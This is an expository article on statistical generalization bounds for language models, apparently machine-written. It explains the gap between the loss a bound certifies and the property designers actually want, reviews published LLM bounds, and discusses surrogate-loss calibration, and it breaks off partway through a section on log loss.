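# What a generalization bound certifies: the measured loss and the property designers want

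## Where the loss enters a generalization bound

A generalization bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory, which studies how well rules learned from data perform on new data. The theorem limits, with a stated probability, how much worse a model's average score can be over the whole source of the data than on a finite sample from it. Researchers have proved such bounds for simple classifiers, neural networks and, more recently, large language models. People who worry about the reliability of AI systems are drawn to them because the bounds also cover cases that nobody has tested.

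The score in the theorem is a number that someone chose to compute on each example. Designers usually want something else, such as correct code, honest reports, or harmless advice. The derivation of the simplest bound shows where the score enters and how few conditions it has to meet.

### The scored sample

Suppose a clinic runs a language model that answers patients' medical questions. The clinic has n questions, each with a physician's reference answer, and an automatic grader that compares the model's answer with the reference and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a fail. The clinic wants medically sound answers, so soundness is the target property, and the grader's mark is a proxy for it.

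Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook, builds the theory from a few objects that carry over directly. A hypothesis h is one candidate model, and the hypothesis class is the set of all candidates from which training may select. The loss ℓ(h, z) is the number computed when model h meets example z, here the grader's mark on one question. This reference calls it the measured loss, to keep it apart from the training loss that the learning algorithm minimizes. The empirical risk is the average measured loss on the sample, and the population risk is the expected measured loss on a fresh example from the same distribution:

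Rₙ(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)]

R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)]

The clinic can compute Rₙ(h) but not R(h), which averages over questions that patients have not yet asked. The difference R(h) − Rₙ(h) is the sampling gap, and a generalization bound is an upper limit on it.

In Seldin's account, the loss encodes how much the user of an algorithm cares about different mistakes, and the standard losses are convenient defaults that may not suit a given application. He gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner. If a call to the fire brigade costs 2,000 kroner, a missed fire costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm. If the house is worth 10,000,000 kroner, the ratio becomes 5,000, so the best prediction strategy may change too. These prices can't be learned from sensor data, however much is collected. The clinic's grader also depends on a decision about how much each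 mistake matters, and the decision is rather crude, because an overdose and a forgotten side effect both count as 1.

### A bound for one fixed model

Start with a clinic that settles on its model before it collects the questions. The n losses are then independent random numbers between 0 and 1, all with mean R(h), and the problem is the same as estimating the bias of a coin from n flips. Hoeffding's inequality gives the answer. For any ε > 0,

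P( R(h) − Rₙ(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

To prove the bound, let D be the sum of the n differences R(h) − ℓ(h, zᵢ). The bad event is then D ≥ nε, which for any λ > 0 is the same event as exp(λD) ≥ exp(λnε). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random variable is at least t with probability at most its mean divided by t, so the probability of the bad event is at most E[exp(λD)] / exp(λnε). Because the examples are independent, the expectation factors into n expectations, one per example. Hoeffding's lemma, which requires only that the loss lie in an interval of length 1, bounds each factor by exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

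Setting the right-hand side of the inequality equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.004. The probability is over the draw of the sample, so at most one sample in twenty would make the model look better than it is by more than 0.004.

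The bound depends on the questions being independent. If the clinic's 100,000 questions were all copies of a single question that the model fails half the time, and the model's one attempt were copied too, the empirical risk would be 0 or 1 and would always differ from the true value by one half. The new questions must also come from the same source as the old ones. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter, where accuracy can change dramatically.

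### The price of choosing a model

The margin of 0.004 does not hold for a model that the clinic selected because it did well on the same questions. Seldin illustrates the problem with a class that contains every possible rule for predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees n of 2n students. Some rule in the class fits those n perfectly, so its empirical risk is zero. Its predictions for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half, are no better than chance, so its expected error is at least one quarter.

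The remedy is to make the guarantee hold for all candidates at once. Give each model h a share π(h) of the permitted failure probability, with shares that sum to at most 1, and fix the shares before looking at the data. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately with failure probability π(h)δ. By the union bound, the probability that the inequality fails for at least one model is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

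R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + sqrt( ln(1/(π(h)δ)) / (2n) )

It remains to choose the shares, and description length offers a natural way. Write each model as a string of bits under a prefix-free code, one in which no model's string is the beginning of another's. Kraft's inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use to connect codes with probability distributions, guarantees that the numbers 2^(−length) sum to at most 1. They can therefore serve as the shares. A model described in C bits gets π(h) = 2^(−C), and its sampling gap satisfies

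R(h) − Rₙ(h) ≤ sqrt( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With C = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, C ln 2 is about 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Their sum divided by 200,000 is 0.00348, and the square root of that is about 0.059. If the grader fails 4% of the answers in the sample, the clinic can state with 95% confidence that the grader would fail at most 9.9% of answers to new questions from the same source.

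Almost all of the 0.059 margin comes from the length of the description. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the margin only to 0.0595. Adding bits to the description can raise it far more. At roughly 288,500 bits, or 36 kilobytes, the margin reaches 1 and the bound becomes vacuous, since no loss between 0 and 1 could exceed it.

A language model can have a C of a thousand bits, or 125 bytes, because the code may take for granted anything fixed independently of the sample, including a complete pretrained model. C then counts only the bits that describe the change made by later training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) counts this way. If the compressed file does not mark its own end, the code needs extra bits to do so. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi,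 Finzi and colleagues, 2023), which computes bounds of this type for real models, accounts for these bits by adding 2 ln C to the numerator. In the clinic's case, this raises 0.0590 to 0.0596.

Other families of bounds account for selection differently. Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) analysis handles classes too large to list by counting the distinct patterns of labels that the class can produce on 2n points. If that count is m, the margin becomes sqrt(8 ln(2m/δ)/n). PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a model drawn at random from a distribution ρ that may depend on the data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) credits the first of them to McAllester. Their complexity term grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from a distribution π fixed in advance, which measures how far the data moved the choice. Seldin compares VC bounds to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance, and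 PAC-Bayes bounds to a restaurant where they pay on leaving for the dishes they took. If ρ puts all its weight on one model with a C-bit description, the divergence is exactly C ln 2, and the result is the description-length bound, apart from a small logarithmic term. The sharper PAC-Bayes bounds also have a smaller margin when the empirical risk is low. For the clinic's model at 4%, the margin drops from 0.059 to about 0.038. All of these bounds have the population risk on the left and the empirical risk of the same loss on the right, and they differ only in the complexity term.

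### What the proof never uses

The derivation used the loss's range in Hoeffding's lemma and its value on each sampled example in the empirical risk. The range can be any finite interval [a, b]. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states the description-length guarantee for all such losses, with the margin multiplied by b − a. The inequality holds even for a bounded loss that nobody can compute, but the empirical risk on its right-hand side is then unknown, so the clinic learns nothing from it.

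These requirements are so weak that every step of the proof would still hold if the clinic's grader were replaced with a program that fails every answer containing an odd number of characters. The 1,000-bit model would have the same 0.059 margin, but for the rate of odd-length answers. The proof doesn't depend on the subject being medical, and it doesn't assume that the reference answers are right.

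This indifference also helps the designer. Suppose physicians read each sampled answer and mark it 1 if it would endanger the patient, and the clinic accepts their verdict as the definition of danger. Their mark is then a bounded loss with a known value on every example, and the theorem applies to it with the same margin. Learning theory therefore allows a bound on a safety loss, but the clinic must have such a loss and be able to afford to evaluate it on the sample.

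The clinic must fix the loss without looking at how the models score, for the same reason that it must fix the shares π(h) in advance. If it tries ten graders on the sample and reports the most favorable result, it has made another selection, which the original bound doesn't cover. It can restore the guarantee by dividing δ by ten, which adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to a numerator of 696.

The proof also does not depend on the training procedure. The union bound covers every model in the class at once, so the guarantee is valid however the clinic arrived at its model. Training does affect the value of the bound, because it determines the empirical risk and the description length, but it does not have to minimize the measured loss or any other loss. The bound on the grader's fail rate holds even if the clinic's model learned to predict the next word of internet text and then to please human raters.

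Zhu and colleagues study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a language model on the verdicts of a verifier such as a set of unit tests. Their bound depends on the final model only through its prior probability and its empirical reward, so they note that the reward in the bound "need not match the training objective", and they bound task accuracy even when training optimizes a richer objective. They also train a large teacher model without regard to its size and then distil its ability into a compact student, so the bound's complexity penalty depends only on the student's description.

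Zhu and colleagues resolve a problem the clinic would also face. A language model usually samples its words at random, so it can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next, and the loss is no longer a fixed function of the model and question. They rewrite the sampling step so that all the randomness comes from noise whose distribution does not depend on the model. The question and the noise then fully determine a given model's answer. With the noise treated as part of the example, the same argument applies, and the population risk averages over both questions and random draws. They add a term for the error in estimating the average reward from a limited number of answers per question, which they can shrink by generating more answers.

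### The three terms

Write v(h) for the violation rate of the target property: in the clinic's case, the probability that the model's answer to a fresh question is medically unsound. Adding and subtracting the population risk and the empirical risk gives

v(h) = Rₙ(h) + [R(h) − Rₙ(h)] + [v(h) − R(h)]

or in words,

violation rate of the target property = empirical risk + sampling gap + specification gap

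The violation rate v(h) is the sum of the empirical risk, the sampling gap (population risk minus empirical risk) and the specification gap (violation rate minus population risk). This identity holds for every model, loss and distribution. The clinic observes the empirical risk, and the theorem gives an upper bound on the sampling gap. The proof never uses v(h), so the specification gap does not appear in it.

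Suppose the grader fails 4% of sampled answers and would fail 5% of all answers, while physicians who read every answer would find 15% unsound. The sampling gap is 0.01, well within the guaranteed 0.059, and the specification gap is 0.10. With a pass-or-fail grader, the specification gap is the share of all answers that are unsound but pass minus the share that are sound but fail. Here those shares might be 12% and 2%. The gap can be negative if the grader is strict, and it can be zero even when both error rates are large, because they cancel. It is guaranteed to be zero for every model only if the grader and the physicians always agree, apart from cases of probability zero.

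*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a similar distinction using a different decomposition. It divides the excess risk, the amount by which a trained model's population risk exceeds that of the best possible function, into three parts. Optimization error arises because training stops short of the best fit to the sample, estimation error because the sample is finite, and approximation error because the class may not contain the best function. All three concern the specified objective. The paper treats the mismatch between that objective and the developer's intent as a separate error, which would remain if the other three were zero.

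Their objective is the one that training optimizes, whereas the specification gap here depends on the measured loss. A clinic that could only afford to train against a cheap grader can therefore still use a slower, more faithful one in the bound, and so reduce the specification gap of its certificate without retraining. More data from the cheap grader reduces only the sampling gap. With ten million questions instead of 100,000, the margin on that gap falls from 0.059 to 0.0059, but the difference of 10 percentage points between the grader and the physicians does not change.

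## What published bounds for language models certify

For a loss between 0 and 1, the description-length bound is vacuous once the description exceeds about 2.9 bits per example. The weights of even a small language model take up billions of bits, so an informative bound requires a shorter description or more examples. Researchers have done both since 2023, and each choice has changed what the bound applies to.

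### Whole documents as examples

In 2023 Lotfi and colleagues published what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. They treated each document as one example, because documents can be independent draws even though the words inside them are not. Their main loss is the one that pretraining minimizes, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). On a document of L tokens, bits per dimension is

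BPD = −(1/L) · [log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})]

A token's loss is one bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, and ten bits if the model gave it probability 1/1,024. A probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so this loss has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's lemma requires a bounded loss.

The remedy, prediction smoothing, alters the model. At every position it mixes the model's probabilities with the uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

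p_smooth = (1 − α) · p + α/V

No token now has a probability below α/V, so none costs more than log₂(V/α) bits. The loss lies in an interval of length

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α)

and Δ multiplies the margin. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 shortens the interval from 22.2 bits to 18.8. The price is that smoothing can add up to 0.15 bits to the cost of a token, where before it could add only 0.01. The researchers pick the α that gives the lowest bound and count the bits needed to specify it as part of the model.

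To shorten the model's description, researchers start from random weights that a seed can reproduce and train only a short vector. A fixed random matrix expands this vector into updates for the model's large weight matrices. The description then has to contain only some settings and the vector, with its entries rounded to a few possible values.

They trained GPT-2 models, an early family of language models, in this way on OpenWebText, a corpus of more than 9 billion tokens. For the version with 124 million parameters, the best bound is 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. They also bound top-k error, the share of tokens that are not among the model's k most probable predictions. The bound is 96.41% for k = 1 and 58.34% for k = 100. Models of up to 849 million parameters had similar bounds, the best being 11.95 bits per token.

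The top-1 bound certifies that, with high probability over the draw of the documents, the compressed model's first guess will be wrong, on average, for at most 96.41% of the tokens in a new document from the same source. This is a weak claim about a weak model. The compressed model with the best bound on bits per dimension scored 10.53 bits on validation text, against 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2, and the compressed models often write ungrammatical text. The ordinary model's bound is 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. The paper's impact statement also warns that generalization bounds may not capture properties such as a model's biases.

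### Tokens as examples

A corpus has far more tokens than documents, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that uses the number of tokens as the sample size. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses independence only to split one expectation into a product. For text, one can instead take the difference between the loss on each token and its expected value given all the preceding tokens. Each difference has mean zero given those tokens, so one can bound the factors one at a time with Hoeffding's lemma, starting from the last token, which gives Azuma's inequality.

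The quantity on the left of the bound changes too. It is now

(1/m) · Σᵢ E[ loss on token i | the tokens that preceded it in the sample ]

This average uses only the contexts in the data, and only the next token varies. Suppose the corpus contains "The nurse brought the patient a" followed by "blanket". The bound covers the model's loss if the next word were drawn again and turned out to be "chair". It does not cover a sentence whose opening never appears in the corpus, and the paper states this limit.

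With so many examples, the researchers no longer needed to train a model in a special way. They evaluated the published LLaMA2 models, with weights rounded to about two bits each, on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Measured loss | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | LLaMA2-70B | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per token, at most | 4.28 | 4.51 | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| Top-1 error, at most | 47.50% | 47.85% | 58.26% | 99.99% |
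| Top-100 error, at most | 12.56% | 14.44% | 25.04% | 99.68% |

For the smallest of these models, the bound certifies that the rounded model's first guess would be wrong at most 47.5% of the time, on average, if every next token in the corpus were drawn afresh in its existing context. The larger models fit the data better but have worse bounds, because their descriptions are longer. At two bits per weight, the margin on a loss between 0 and 1 is about 0.06 for 7 billion parameters and 0.20 for 70 billion. The order of the models in the table therefore reflects the length of their descriptions and is not a ranking of their ability.

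Although the contexts are fixed, the paper argues that a model that had merely memorized its corpus would do badly on redrawn tokens, because the next token is often hard to predict even in a known context. The paper approximates the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to redraw tokens, and reports a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a single model family, and no theorem connects the two quantities. Restricting the bound to known contexts does little harm in antibody design, because biologists there start from known sequences and propose changes to them. For a model with 94 million parameters trained on antibody sequences, the bound on top-1 error is 19.40%.

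The LLaMA2-Chat models, which Meta fine-tuned for dialogue, have worse bounds than the base models. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuning hurt next-token prediction. A developer who chose between the two by their bounds would pick a base model, even for an application that needs dialogue.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the same average over fixed contexts with a sharper inequality. Azuma's inequality gives a margin of Δ · sqrt(C/2), where C is the length of the model's description in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) divided by the number of tokens. The new bound replaces this margin with a leading term proportional to C, which helps when C is small, plus smaller terms that depend on how much the loss varies, on smoothing, and on how much rounding the weights degrades the model.

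They apply the bound to compute-optimal models, whose developers divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and data to get the lowest loss. The best division is about 20 tokens per parameter. In their example, with three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, C is about 1/9 and the leading term is 11/9, or 1.2 nats. With Δ at 11 nats, the Azuma margin would be about 2.6 nats. The other terms bring the total gap to 1.8 nats. Adding this gap to a training loss of about 2 nats guarantees a loss of at most 3.8 nats per token, compared with 11 for uniform guessing. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among 45 tokens, and a loss of 2 nats to choosing evenly among about 7.

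The measured bounds are for Pythia, an open family of models trained on a corpus called the Pile, with weights rounded to four bits and a confidence of 99%. The researchers left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it didn't work after rounding. For the remaining models, the bound improves with size. The number of bits per token and the largest terms in the bound stay constant, but the loss varies less and rounding does less harm.

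In the title, "generalize better" therefore refers to log loss on redrawn tokens. Finzi and colleagues write that it may be more relevant to bound the difference in quality between a model's own text and natural text. Showing that low log loss implies anything about behaviour would require a separate theorem.

Newer theory again bounds the loss on unseen documents, but only for documents generated by an assumed random process. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, assume that the probability of the next token is the product of a factor for linguistic rules that all documents share and a factor for a hidden context specific to the document. For a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, they bound the log loss on the last token of a new document in terms of the number of documents,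 their length and the vocabulary size. Such a result can help explain why transformers learn efficiently, which compression bounds are not designed to do. It does not certify a deployed model, because real text does not follow the assumed process. Kong and colleagues note that real next-token distributions put almost all their probability on a few tokens, which their model cannot reproduce.

### Answers that a verifier accepts

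Zhu and colleagues come closer to bounding what a user would want to know, because their loss measures whether a complete answer passes a check. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, separately on each of four domains.

To move the randomness of a sampled answer into noise that does not depend on the model, they use the Gumbel-max construction. At each step the model gives every token v a score, called a logit, and draws a token from the resulting probabilities. The construction makes the same draw by another route. It takes a noise value ξ_v for each token from a fixed distribution, the standard Gumbel, and outputs the token with the largest value of

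logit_v / τ + ξ_v

where τ is the sampling temperature. To see that this works, write ξ_v as −ln E_v, where E_v is an exponential waiting time with mean 1, and let p_v be the probability that the model gives to token v. The largest sum then belongs to the token with the smallest E_v/p_v. This ratio is itself an exponential waiting time, with rate p_v, and the waiting time with rate p_v ends first with probability p_v.

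Zhu and colleagues also had to keep the description of the update short, and ordinary fine-tuning changes too many numbers for that. They trained their compact student to match the token probabilities of a teacher trained with reinforcement learning, using answers that the student generated. The student's update in each of 249 places in the network is a combination of 16 fixed random matrices, projected onto the main directions of the existing weights. Training sets only the 16 coefficients in each place, or 3,984 numbers in all. The researchers rounded each number to one of five levels and compressed the result. The longest of the four descriptions has 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte.

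The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the compact student directly by reinforcement learning, without distillation, gave a weaker bound, 15% lower on average. Even the smallest standard LoRA fine-tuning update gave only vacuous bounds for the 4-billion-parameter model.

With m training questions, a random subsample of m₀ questions on which to measure accuracy, and n answers to each, the bound is

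accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − sqrt( ln(3/δ) / (2m₀) ) − (1 + 1/√n) · sqrt( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / (2m) )

where C is again the description length in bits. The researchers used m₀ = 4,096, n = 64 and δ = 0.05, so the first penalty is 2.2 percentage points. Inserting the published sizes gives the total margins in the last column.

| Domain | What counts as a pass | Training questions | Bits | Margin, in points |
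|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A symbolic checker accepts the final answer | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | The program passes the task's unit tests | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | The boxed answer matches the reference exactly | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | The database query returns the reference result | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The bounds are 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy, as reported. They are also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so they certify an improvement from training. For programming, the bound certifies with 95% confidence that the compressed student, sampling at temperature 1 and writing at most 4,096 tokens, will pass the unit tests on new tasks from the same source at a rate no more than 7.7 points below the measured rate. A program that passes its tests can still be incorrect if the tests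 miss an error.

Researchers can choose which loss to bound, as work on text-to-SQL, the task of turning an English question into a database query, shows. Training used a reward of 1 for a query with the right result, 0 for a wrong result and −1 for malformed output. The main bound is on binary accuracy, which scores wrong results and malformed output the same. An appendix repeats the calculation for the three-level reward and reports 0.56, but calls the figure an accuracy bound. If it is a lower bound on expected reward, it also holds for accuracy, because malformed outputs can only pull the reward below the accuracy. A lower bound on accuracy need not hold for expected reward.

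The base model scores only about 4% on Text-to-SQL, where the grader requires a particular wrapper around the query. Some of the certified gain may come from learning this format rather than learning to write queries, and the bound does not distinguish the two.

These guarantees no longer hold when the questions come from a different source. Zhu and colleagues show that labelled questions from the new source restore a guarantee, and because they did not use those questions to choose the model, the description length drops out of the formula. With 4,096 such questions and 64 answers to each, the margin is about 2.4 points for a model of any size, including the uncompressed teacher. A developer who can obtain fresh test data will therefore get a tighter guarantee from it. The compression bound is more useful as evidence that training produced something general, since it is computed from the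 same questions the model trained on.

### Which answer a judge prefers

A reward model scores answers so that another model can train on the scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, propose one that first infers how much weight a prompt gives to goals such as honesty and helpfulness, and which features an answer has, and then combines the two into a score. Both inferences are probability distributions. The measured loss is preference error: it is 1 if the model scores the preferred answer no higher than the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. For N comparisons, their PAC-Bayes theorem gives a margin of

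sqrt( (D + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln N + 8) / (2N − 1) )

where D adds up, over all N comparisons, the divergences between the inferred distributions and fixed prior ones.

The paper reports no numerical value for this bound, and there is reason to doubt that it would be small. D is a sum over the sample, so it grows with the sample size. If each comparison contributes κ nats on average, the margin levels off near sqrt(κ/2), however many comparisons one collects. At κ = 2 that limit is 1, which makes the bound vacuous. The proof also has a gap, because it derives the divergence for a single comparison and then substitutes the sum over all of them without an intermediate step. It also includes no term for the network weights, which training fits to the same data.

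The paper's subtitle refers to "authentic human preferences", but the training comparisons come from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 annotated. Even a sound and tight version of the bound would therefore limit only how often the reward model disagrees with GPT-4 about a new pair of answers.

### The certified statements side by side

| Paper | Measured loss | Certified statement | A property on which it is silent |
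|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | Bits per token; top-k error | A compressed GPT-2 model's first guess is wrong for at most 96.41% of tokens in new documents, on average | Whether its text is biased |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | The same, token by token | Rounded LLaMA2-7B's first guess is wrong at most 47.5% of the time on redrawn tokens in existing contexts | Whether it answers questions truthfully |
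| Finzi and colleagues | Log loss per token | The log loss of rounded, smoothed Pythia models on redrawn tokens stays below a limit that falls with size | The quality of the text they generate |
| Kong and colleagues | Log loss on a document's last token | A transformer's loss is limited if text follows the assumed process | Performance on real text |
| Zhu and colleagues | Failure on a verifier's check | The student's pass rate on new questions is at most 6 to 11 points below the measured rate, depending on the domain | Whether code that passes its tests is secure |
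| Liu and colleagues | Preference error | No numerical guarantee; the theorem concerns disagreement with GPT-4's labels | Whether people would prefer the same answers |

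## When a bound on one loss yields a bound on another

Lotfi and colleagues calculated separate bounds for bits per token and top-1 error in next-token prediction, but they could have derived a bound on the second from the first. If a model's first guess is wrong, some other token has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct token has probability at most one half and the loss is at least one bit. The share of wrong first guesses therefore cannot exceed the average number of bits per token. For the rounded LLaMA2-7B, that average is at most 4.28, so the derived bound on the error rate is 428%, compared with 47.5% from the separate calculation.

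Guarantees do carry over from one loss to another in several well-studied cases, but they often lose most of their strength on the way.

### A loss that is never smaller

If one loss is at least as large as another on every example, its average is at least as large too, and any upper limit on the larger population risk also holds for the smaller. The standard example comes from classification with two classes. Suppose the clinic trains a classifier to sort patients' messages into urgent (y = +1) and routine (y = −1). The classifier computes a score f(x) for message x and predicts "urgent" if the score is positive. The product m = y · f(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. Classification error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The hinge loss is

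max(0, 1 − m)

The hinge loss is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, so it is never smaller than the classification error. If a clinic limits its message classifier's scores to a finite range and obtains a bound of 0.2 on the hinge loss, the classifier will get at most 20% of new messages wrong.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) point out in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that minimizing the number of errors directly is computationally infeasible for many model classes. Designers instead train on the hinge loss, a surrogate loss whose convexity makes the search for a good model tractable.

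Bounds obtained this way can be loose, as *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) notes. One reason is noise in the labels. For example, if 40% of messages of a certain kind turn out to be urgent, and nothing in the text shows which ones, the best policy is to call them all routine, which is wrong 40% of the time. The lowest possible average hinge loss on these messages is 0.8, at a score of −1, so even for the best classifier, the hinge loss would give an upper limit of 80% on the error rate.

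### From excess loss to excess error

Bartlett and colleagues remove this inflation by comparing each loss with its own minimum. Write R(f) for the classification error of f, and R\* for the lowest error that any function could achieve. For a surrogate φ(m), write R_φ(f) and R\*_φ for the corresponding averages. Bartlett and colleagues prove that

ψ( R(f) − R\* ) ≤ R_φ(f) − R\*_φ

for every function f and every distribution, where ψ depends only on the surrogate.

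To see what ψ is, consider a message that is urgent with probability (1 + θ)/2. Calling it routine instead of urgent raises the chance of error by θ. For the convex surrogates below, the cheapest score on the wrong side is zero, which costs φ(0). The best score of all has an expected loss of

H = min over s of [ (1 + θ)/2 · φ(s) + (1 − θ)/2 · φ(−s) ]

The difference φ(0) − H is ψ(θ), the least that the wrong decision adds to the surrogate loss. Because ψ is convex, the inequality for single messages carries over to the average. An excess surrogate loss of 0.01 then has these consequences:

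| Surrogate | φ(m) | ψ(θ) | Excess error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | θ | 0.01 |
| Squared, cut off at m = 1 | max(0, 1 − m)² | θ² | 0.10 |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | 1 − sqrt(1 − θ²) | 0.14 |

A classifier within 0.01 of the best possible squared loss may therefore make ten percentage points more errors than necessary. For example, suppose every message is urgent with probability 0.55 and the classifier gives each a score of zero, which counts as routine. Its squared loss is 1, and the minimum is 4 · 0.55 · 0.45 = 0.99. It is wrong 55% of the time, while the lowest possible error rate is 45%. Bartlett and colleagues show that for any surrogate, some distribution comes arbitrarily close to the limit that ψ sets, so no tighter inequality of this form holds for all distributions.

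The worst case arises only when messages are almost equally likely to belong to either class. If every message is at least 75% likely to belong to one of the two classes, each wrong decision raises the expected error by at least 0.5 and the squared loss by at least the square of that increase. The excess squared loss is then at least half the excess error, so if the excess squared loss is 0.01, the excess error is at most 0.02. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this improvement for cases where the two classes are rarely almost equally likely.

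Some reasonable-looking surrogates provide no guarantee. The theorem is informative only if the surrogate is classification-calibrated, which means that for any message whose probability of being urgent isn't 50%, every score on the wrong side of zero has an expected loss above the minimum by at least some fixed amount. A convex surrogate has this property exactly when it has a single, negative slope at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give a counterexample that equals exp(−2m) for negative margins m and exp(−m) for positive ones. It is convex and always decreasing, but has a kink at zero. For messages that are urgent 40% of the time, its expected loss is lowest at a score of zero. A classifier can get arbitrarily close to that minimum by giving all of these messages tiny positive scores, but it would then call every one urgent and be wrong 60% of the time.

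These results are hard to use in a certificate. A generalization bound limits R_φ(f), but the clinic can't tell how much of that loss is excess because it doesn't know R\*_φ, which depends on the noise in the labels. It would be simpler for the clinic to apply the generalization theorem directly to classification error. Surrogate theory is more useful for explaining why training on a convenient loss produces accurate classifiers.

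### Restricted model classes

The minima R\* and R\*_φ range over all functions, while a real training run searches one class H, such as linear models or networks of a given size. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, argues that guarantees about all functions are not relevant to learning with a restricted class. H-consistency bounds compare the model with the best member of its class instead. In the general form given by Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, such a bound is

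R(h) − R\*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ( R_φ(h) − R\*_φ(H) + M_φ(H) )

where R\*(H) and R\*_φ(H) are the lowest values within the class, and Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0, such as t or the square root of t. The term M is the minimizability gap:

M_φ(H) = R\*_φ(H) − E_x[ min over h in H of the expected loss of h on x ]

The gap is the difference between the lowest average loss that one model from the class can achieve on all messages and the average loss if the clinic could pick a different model from the class for each message. It is zero for the class of all measurable functions and generally positive for smaller classes, according to *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024).

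Suppose every message is clearly urgent or clearly routine, and the class contains all functions with scores between −1/2 and 1/2. The lowest hinge loss in the class is then 1/2 on any message. One model can reach this minimum on every message, so the minimizability gap is zero. Consider a model in the class with an average hinge loss of 0.51. Its excess over the best of all functions is 0.51, so the theory of the previous subsection guarantees only that it is wrong on at most 51% of messages. Its excess over the best model in the class is 0.01. Every wrong prediction has a hinge loss of at least 1, which is 1/2 more than the class's minimum, so the model can be wrong on at most 2% of messages.

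The older bound included the approximation error, which is how far the class falls short of the best possible function. H-consistency bounds instead use the minimizability gap, which is never larger than the approximation error and can be smaller, so *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) describes them as more informative.

A large gap still makes the bound useless. Suppose half the messages are urgent, half are routine, and the class contains only constant scores. The best constant has a hinge loss of 1, while choosing a separate score for each message would bring the loss to zero, so the gap is 1. Even for a model that minimizes the hinge loss perfectly within this class, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. To use an H-consistency bound numerically, a designer has to know something about this gap, which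 depends on the unknown distribution.

The choice of surrogate also affects Γ. The hinge loss gives a linear Γ, but its kinks slow optimization. Smooth losses such as the logistic loss are easier to optimize but typically give a square-root Γ. Mohri and Zhong construct a loss that is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and curves smoothly outside this interval. When one class is even slightly more likely, the best score under this loss is at least 1 away from zero. A score on the wrong side of zero therefore always raises the expected surrogate loss by an amount proportional to the extra error, which makes Γ linear.

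For some properties, the usual surrogates have no useful Γ. Adversarial error counts a prediction as wrong if any small, permitted change to the input would make it wrong. A natural surrogate is the highest value of a convex loss over the same changes. Zhong proves that no non-trivial H-consistency bound connects the two, under assumptions that most common hypothesis classes satisfy. Bringing such a surrogate close to its minimum therefore does not, in general, guarantee that adversarial error is also near its minimum. Zhong does obtain bounds for some non-convex surrogates.

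### Log loss and the properties of generated text

Log loss has the widest reach of any loss discussed here. Let p be the distribution of text from the source and q the distribution of text that the model generates. The model's excess log loss, in nats, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p‖q) = E_p[ ln p(x) − ln q(x) ]

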